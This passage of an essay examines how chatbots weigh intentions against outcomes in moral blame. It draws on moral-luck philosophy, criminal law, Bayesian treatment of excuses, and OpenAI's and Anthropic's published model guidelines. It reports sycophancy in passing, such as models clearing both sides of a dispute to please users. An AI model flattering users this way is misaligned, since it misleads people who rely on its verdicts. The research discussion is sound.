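Politeness to the user may explain some of models' leniency, but not all of it. A polite model should forgive a user's accident more readily than a stranger's, and Klem and Peters' finding that chatbots often clear both sides of the same dispute fits this. But models also attribute kinder motives than people do to Dr Bauer, the physician who reports a colleague, and he is a character in a story, not a user. If politeness were the cause, verdicts on the narrator should also become harsher when forum posts are retold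 in the third person, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva found no clear shift in that direction.

The usual measures of sycophancy are poorly suited to settling this. *FIGS* (2026) points out that ELEPHANT's scores for individual replies count a warm acknowledgment of the user's feelings as sycophancy, so a cold reply can score better than one that is kind but firm. Tests that present both sides of a dispute, like Klem and Peters', measure more directly whether a model sides with the user.

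*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) also found that the models scoring replies sometimes counted kind words about another person in the story as validation of the user. If a user complains about her mother and the reply defends the mother, the scorer may count that as validating the user. This error hides the difference between users and third parties that the politeness explanation predicts.

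A better test would use one accident and change only the user's part in it. For example, a driver reverses into a parked bicycle that he couldn't have seen, and the user is either the driver, the bicycle's owner, or somebody who read about it in a newspaper. A polite model would be most lenient when the user is the driver and harshest when the user owns the bicycle. A model that gives great weight to innocent intentions would reach about the same verdict each time. The facts would have to come from a source that all three accept, such as a camera recording, so that the model has no reason to trust one version more than another.

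### Western text as a possible baseline

The weight people give to intentions varies between societies, so the weight a model gives them could depend on whose writing it learns from. If most pretraining text is in English and comes from Western writers, a model might learn to weigh intentions as those writers do. It would then seem to give intentions more weight than, for example, the Yasawans in Fiji do.

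This might explain why models give intentions a lot of weight, but not why they give them more weight than Western participants do. A model that had learned the views of ordinary Americans should judge Grace's case roughly as they do. The difference could arise if writing differs from everyday judgment. That is plausible, since novels describe what characters think, and court opinions and philosophy papers discuss intent at length, while a person answering a survey question about a drowned child may think mainly about the child.

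No experiment described here tests either idea. Itzhak and colleagues list the text's composition and linguistic framing among the features of pretraining that might produce biases, but they didn't vary either one. Asking an existing chatbot about Grace in several languages wouldn't be enough, because the same fine-tuning affects its answers in every language and it may work less well in some of them. A stronger test would be to train otherwise identical base models on text from different societies, give them all the same fine-tuning, and compare their verdicts on all four versions of each story.

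## What weighting an aligned model should have

Developers who knew where a model's weighting came from would still have to decide whether to change it. Copying the average person's weighting would be difficult, because people give outcomes more weight when they judge one case than when they compare two, and the weight varies between societies. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether outcomes should count at all.

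### Philosophers on luck

Immanuel Kant argued in *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that a good will is good in itself, even if misfortune keeps it from achieving anything. For Kant, a person with a good will uses every available means to achieve their aim, rather than merely wishing for it. On this view, Grace is no better or worse a person because someone secretly filled the sugar jar with poison, or because the powder she took for poison turned out to be sugar.

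Kant did count outcomes against people who had already done wrong. In a 1797 essay, he imagined a murderer who comes to your door looking for your friend. You lie and say he has gone out. Kant thought that if your friend really had slipped out, and the murderer met him in the street and killed him, others could justly hold you responsible for the death. If you had told the truth, he thought, you would bear no responsibility, whatever happened. Many readers find this view of lying absurd, but participants judged Peter Garmess similarly, punishing him severely for the death only when they also thought him negligent.

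Adam Smith observed in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that people accept in the abstract that only intentions deserve praise or blame, but let results sway them in particular cases. He explained that gratitude and resentment respond to whatever causes pleasure or pain, so we are briefly angry even at a stone that hurts us. Smith thought society was better off for this inconsistency. If people resented bad intentions as much as bad deeds, every court would become "a real inquisition" into private thoughts. Resentment of accidents also makes people careful. These benefits don't show that an unlucky person is more to blame than a lucky one.

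The modern debate began in 1976 with two papers, both called "Moral Luck". In one, Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, a distress at having done it himself that no bystander can share. We would try to console him, but would think less of him if he were consoled too easily. In the other paper, Thomas Nagel gave an example much like Kneer and Machery's bath story. A parent who has left a baby in a running bath rushes upstairs, knowing that what she finds will determine whether she has done something awful or merely been careless.

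The parent's case conflicts with the control principle, which holds that people are responsible only for what they can control. Abandoning the principle seems unfair, but Nagel argued that applying it consistently leaves very little to judge. Grace doesn't control whether the powder is poison, and she didn't choose the upbringing that made her careless or arrange for the jar to be within reach on the one day she was distracted.

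Kneer and Machery conclude that the puzzle about luck in outcomes doesn't arise, because most people who compare a lucky and an unlucky agent judge them alike. This is a good reply to philosophers who assumed that everyone would judge the two differently. It is weaker against Nagel's wider argument, since the experiments didn't test luck in character and circumstances, and it can't show that the majority is right.

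In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), T. M. Scanlon separated permissibility from blame. He argued that whether an act is permissible depends on the reasons for and against it, and usually not on the agent's intention. Suppose Grace gives her friend a correctly measured medicine while hoping for a fatal side effect. She does what she ought to do, but her friend would have good reason to end the friendship. For Scanlon, blame is this kind of change in a relationship, in response to the attitude someone has shown. Outcomes can therefore affect blame, because the same carelessness means something different to parents when it has killed their child. This account is hard to apply to a chatbot judging Grace, because the chatbot never had a relationship with her.

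In "The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance" (1989), David Lewis considered why the law punishes failed attempts less than successful ones. Suppose two people each use a poison with a 60% chance of killing, and the law gives 30 years for murder and 10 for an attempt. One victim dies and the other lives. Both poisoners faced the same 60% chance of 30 years when they acted, as if a court had made them draw lots, so their unequal sentences may be less unfair than they look. Lewis suggested that existing practice is a disguised lottery, and he left open whether it was just. Anyone who would object to a judge drawing straws to set a sentence has some reason to object to the existing practice too. The state could also impose the same average penalty without a lottery by giving both poisoners 22 years.

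### Reasons to count outcomes

The simplest argument for counting outcomes is that accidents are evidence of carelessness. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 drivers are careless. In a year, one careless driver in 100 hits somebody, compared with one careful driver in 1,000, so the careless drivers cause 10 accidents and the careful ones 9. If we know only that a driver hit someone, the probability that he is careless rises from 10% to 53%, and it is reasonable to think worse of him.

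However, the accident loses this value once the judge knows what the driver did. If a camera recorded his speed and where he was looking, the judge learns nothing more from the collision about how careful he was. Kneer and Machery add that criminal law and most ethical theories define negligence by how probable the harm was when the person acted. A model that doesn't know how careful someone was can often ask.

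A second argument concerns repair. A person who breaks a neighbour's vase, however innocently, should apologize and offer to pay, while a passer-by has no such duty. So the outcome changes what the person ought to do next. But someone can owe repair without deserving blame. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, an American case from 1910, a crew kept a ship tied to a dock during a violent storm. The court thought the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage to the dock.

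The psychologists Justin Martin and Fiery Cushman offer another defence in *The Adaptive Logic of Moral Luck* (2016). They argue that people learn from penalties. Intentions are hard to observe and easy to lie about, whereas results are usually visible. A waiter who has to pay for every broken glass will learn to carry trays carefully, and nobody has to prove that he was inattentive. The theory also fits people's readiness to forgive harm that nobody could have prevented, since nobody would learn anything from a penalty in that case.

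People learn poorly from results when harm is rare, though. If a careless act ends badly once in 1,000 times, the other 999 people learn that it is safe. When others can see the carelessness itself, as with speeding, penalizing it teaches more drivers than penalizing crashes does. The argument also justifies penalties by their effects, so it doesn't settle whether the unlucky waiter deserves to pay more than a clumsy colleague who has dropped nothing yet. It is even weaker for a chatbot, which can criticize people but usually can't fine them.

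### The law as a test case

Legislators have had to turn these arguments into prison terms. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for US states, distinguishes between causing a death purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. In Kneer and Skoczeń's summary, a reckless person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and a negligent person should have been aware of one. The table applies the Code to Grace and lists the ordinary maximum prison terms.

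| Grace's state of mind | Her friend dies | Her friend is fine |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to kill her, or is sure the powder will | Murder: life | Attempted murder: 10 years |
| Knows there is a serious risk and ignores it | Manslaughter: 10 years | Reckless endangerment: 1 year |
| Should have noticed the risk but didn't | Negligent homicide: 5 years | Usually no crime |
| Took reasonable care | No crime | No crime |

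Under the Code, people are guilty of an attempt if their act would have been a crime had the facts been as they believed. Grace therefore commits attempted murder even though she only stirs in sugar. The Code grades most attempts as seriously as the completed crime, since a criminal who fails may be just as dangerous as one who succeeds. The exceptions are the gravest crimes, including murder.

The control principle would require the same punishment across each row. The law departs from it most clearly for risk-takers, who may face years in prison or no punishment, depending on what happens. One practical reason is that the police can't find everyone who failed to read a label and did no harm. Another is Smith's worry about courts investigating thoughts. Neither reason gives a chatbot grounds to blame Grace more because her friend died. When a user describes a lapse, the model doesn't have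 to detect it, and it isn't deciding whether to send anyone to prison.

Strict liability, which requires no guilty mind, comes closest to judging by outcomes alone. Kneer and Skoczeń write that Western criminal law has a "deep distaste" for it, and the Model Penal Code largely confines it to minor violations that carry no prison term. Civil courts use it more readily, for example when a company's blasting damages nearby houses, because they are deciding who should pay for the damage, and someone has to pay even if the company took every precaution.

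### Four possible targets

Developers could aim for at least four standards. The table compares them on a careless accident, in which Grace uses powder from an unmarked jar and her friend dies, and a failed attempt, in which she mistakes sugar for poison.

| Target | Careless accident | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Match people's first judgments | More blame than if the friend had lived, and much more punishment | Very wrong, but with less blame and punishment than murder |
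| Match people's judgments after reflection | The same blame as if the friend had lived; opinion splits on punishment | Probably about as much blame as murder; punishment uncertain |
| Apply the control principle | Blame and punishment for the carelessness only | The same blame and punishment as murder |
| Report the disagreement | Careless, but people disagree about whether the death adds anything | Seriously wrong, but people disagree about whether it deserves less punishment than murder |

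The entry for failed attempts after reflection is an extrapolation, because Kneer and Machery's paired stories involved careless people and not malicious ones.

Matching people's first judgments is the easiest target to measure, and something like it is already standard. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, found that 52 of the 69 papers it surveyed compared models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts. A model trained to match first judgments would help predict how a jury or an angry neighbour will react. But it would also copy people's hindsight bias, and its developer would have to choose which people to copy.

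A model that matches people's reflective judgments avoids some of that bias and leaves the final say with people. But it is hard to decide what counts as reflection. Kneer and Machery cite earlier studies in which 63% to 90% of people, depending on the study, rejected moral luck when asked about it directly. People can reflect by comparing two stories side by side, but they can also reflect by spending an afternoon with the dead friend's family, which might push them in the opposite direction.

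The control principle is the easiest to audit. A model violates it if its verdict on blame changes when only the outcome does, and researchers can check for that without human ratings. But the developer has to decide how far to follow Nagel's argument, and carelessness is a hard case because Grace never decided to overlook the missing label. The developer would also impose one side of an old dispute on everyone who uses the model. OpenAI raised a related concern in a March 2026 explanation of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That passage is about obedience, but a single rule about accidents would also affect conversations with hundreds of millions of people.

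The argument for having a model report disagreement is that reasonable people often differ on moral questions, so there may be no single correct answer for it to match. Snoswell and colleagues draw this conclusion and recommend testing whether a model's verdicts are reasonable and consistent, and whether users can steer it towards another ethical framework. Only 10 of the 69 papers tested reasonableness. But reporting disagreement risks false balance, since nobody seriously disputes that trying to poison a friend is wrong. Someone deciding whether to rehire a babysitter also needs more than a survey of opinion.

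The targets conflict less in practice than they seem to. On reflection, most people blame a careless person equally whatever the outcome, and the control principle implies the same. People's first judgments do vary with the outcome, but much of that variation comes from hindsight, and few people would defend its influence once they noticed it. A model therefore has good reason to base blame on what someone intended, knew and should have known, and to say so plainly. People who compare both outcomes are closely divided on punishment, so the model should report that disagreement.

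Researchers would find that a model with this default gives intentions more weight than people do when each person reads only one ending. Because this difference is deliberate, it is not in itself a sign of misalignment. It becomes one if the model ignores carelessness or treats claims about intentions as facts.

### When the intention is only a claim

The more weight a judge gives to intentions, the more a false excuse is worth. A model that bases blame on intentions therefore has to be careful about the evidence for them. Bayes' rule shows how much an excuse should change a judge's mind:

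odds of innocence afterwards = odds of innocence before × (share of innocent people who would say this ÷ share of guilty people who would say this)

Suppose the police think there is a 30% chance that Grace is innocent, and she tells them she thought the powder was sugar. If 95% of innocent people in her position would say that, and 95% of guilty people would too, the chance stays at 30%. If only 60% of guilty people would say that, because the rest would confess or keep silent, the chance rises to about 40%.

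Now suppose Grace says that she asked a worker for sugar and he pointed to the jar, and the worker confirms it. A guilty person could rarely produce such confirmation. If the police would expect it in half of innocent cases but only 5% of guilty ones, the probability that she is innocent rises from 30% to 81%.

By the same arithmetic, an excuse that everyone offers shouldn't count against Grace any more than it counts for her. Some models may treat denying wrongdoing as suspicious in itself, which is also a mistake.

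A judge who always believes excuses encourages people to make them. Suppose the judge clears everyone who claims an innocent mistake, and at first 60 of every 100 guilty people do so. The other 40 notice that the excuse works and carries no penalty, and soon all 100 go free. By then the excuse carries no information, although the judge still acts on it. People planning to hurt someone can also prepare an excuse in advance. Chatbots are especially vulnerable because the same model answers everybody, and users can try several wordings and tell others which one worked. Never believing anyone would also fail, because honest people would then gain nothing by giving details that someone could check.

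A chatbot usually can't question the worker, but it can give a conditional answer. If Grace thought the powder was sugar, she meant no harm, and her blame depends on whether she should have asked what was in the jar. If she had doubts, she knowingly put her friend in danger. Grace knows which description fits, so she can use the answer even if the model can't tell whether she is lying. A conditional answer isn't enough when somebody else will act on the verdict, such as an employer who uses a model to review complaints. The model should then point out which claims nobody has verified and what evidence would help settle them.

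### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) called for good faith mainly in reading requests, which models should interpret "assuming positive intent". This doesn't require a model to believe a user's account of the past. A model should help a user apologize for insulting a colleague whether or not the insult was an accident. OpenAI also told models not to enforce law or morality on their own initiative, for example by reporting wrongdoing.

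The same version told models not to change their position just to agree with a user, and not to tell white lies. In one example, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. OpenAI rejected the reply that she surely will if the user is truly sorry, because the model would be lying to ease the user's anxiety. Models were to answer morally unambiguous questions directly, without blanket condemnation. If a user insisted that the model pick a side in a debate, one approved answer was to flip an imaginary coin, but that would be a poor way to judge whether a babysitter was to blame.

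OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the other four are minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. "Intent" here chiefly means what people want from the model, not what they meant when they hurt somebody. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but a model should otherwise approach questions objectively and not guess which view they want to hear. Applied to moral verdicts, that would rule out clearing people of blame merely because they seem to hope for it.

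*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new Spec that bears on the idea of matching reflective judgments. OpenAI wants its models to consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or more time to think, and to help the user reflect. But a model must not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". In a dispute about a babysitter, a model could follow this by asking the parents whether they would blame her as much if the child had been fine, rather than telling them what they would conclude on reflection, which would come closer to deciding for them.

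Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgment, while OpenAI relies more on rules of action. Mowshowitz thinks this difference has widened. The constitution rules out white lies, and it asks Claude to treat ethics as an open field of inquiry rather than adopt one fixed theory, and to present contested questions in a balanced way by default. Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing, the constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that would be best across all of them. Anthropic proposes this for deciding whether to help with risky requests, but it also suits judging excuses, where it means asking how many innocent and how many guilty people would say the same thing.

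These principles exclude flattery and dogmatism, but they don't determine a weighting. An honest model could blame Anna more than Beth, or blame them equally. Harm minimization concerns the effects of the model's own actions. Care extends to everyone affected, including both Grace and her friend's family in the coffee case. Good faith towards users doesn't determine how much good faith to extend to the other people in their stories, who aren't there to explain themselves.

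Examples could fill some of these gaps, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones in the Spec have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. A pair of stories that differ only in their ending would be a better example. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI has invited such suggestions by asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

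### Answering four questions separately

Part of the dispute about outcomes arises because a single verdict has to cover several questions. A model could instead separate wrongness, blame, punishment and repair. In the careless accident, Grace was wrong to use powder from an unmarked jar in a chemical plant. She is as much to blame for that as someone who did the same and harmed no one. Thoughtful people disagree about whether her friend's death should increase her punishment. Because her friend died, she owes the family the truth, an apology and whatever help she can give.

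Grace's failed attempt to poison her friend was gravely wrong, and she is about as blameworthy as a murderer, though many legal systems would punish her less. She caused no injury to compensate, but she owes her friend a great deal for having tried to kill her.

Separate answers let a model count the outcome where the arguments for doing so are strongest. They are also kinder to victims. If a model's only answer is that the death doesn't affect Grace's blame, the friend's family may take it to mean that the death doesn't matter. A second answer, about what Grace owes them, would give the death a great deal of weight. Researchers could also see which answer an outcome changes, which they can't see from a single rating.

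Users may not want four answers. Someone who asks "Was I wrong?" could reasonably see a lecture on punishment and repair as evasion. A model might also use the distinctions to avoid ever supporting a penalty. In the kidney experiment, models often held patients responsible for their habits, then set that responsibility aside when it would have put them at a disadvantage. A model can partly remedy this by answering the user's question first and raising another only when its answer is different and matters to the decision.

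A deeper objection is that the separation isn't neutral. If Scanlon is right that blame is a change in a relationship, the friend's family may properly blame Grace more than a stranger would, and a model that assigns the same amount of blame whoever is judging her contradicts his view. Where people settle disputes by discussing what happened and not what anyone was privately thinking, they may care mainly about repair and find a careful assessment of blame irrelevant or even intrusive.

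People also mix the four questions together in ordinary speech. Apologizing usually means admitting fault, so a blameless driver who hears that he ought to visit the child's family may take it as an accusation. The model would have to tell him explicitly that it isn't one. The model can still consider the questions separately and then reply to Grace in a sentence or two: "You should have asked what was in the jar, and that would be true even if she had lived. But she died, and her family should hear from you how it happened."
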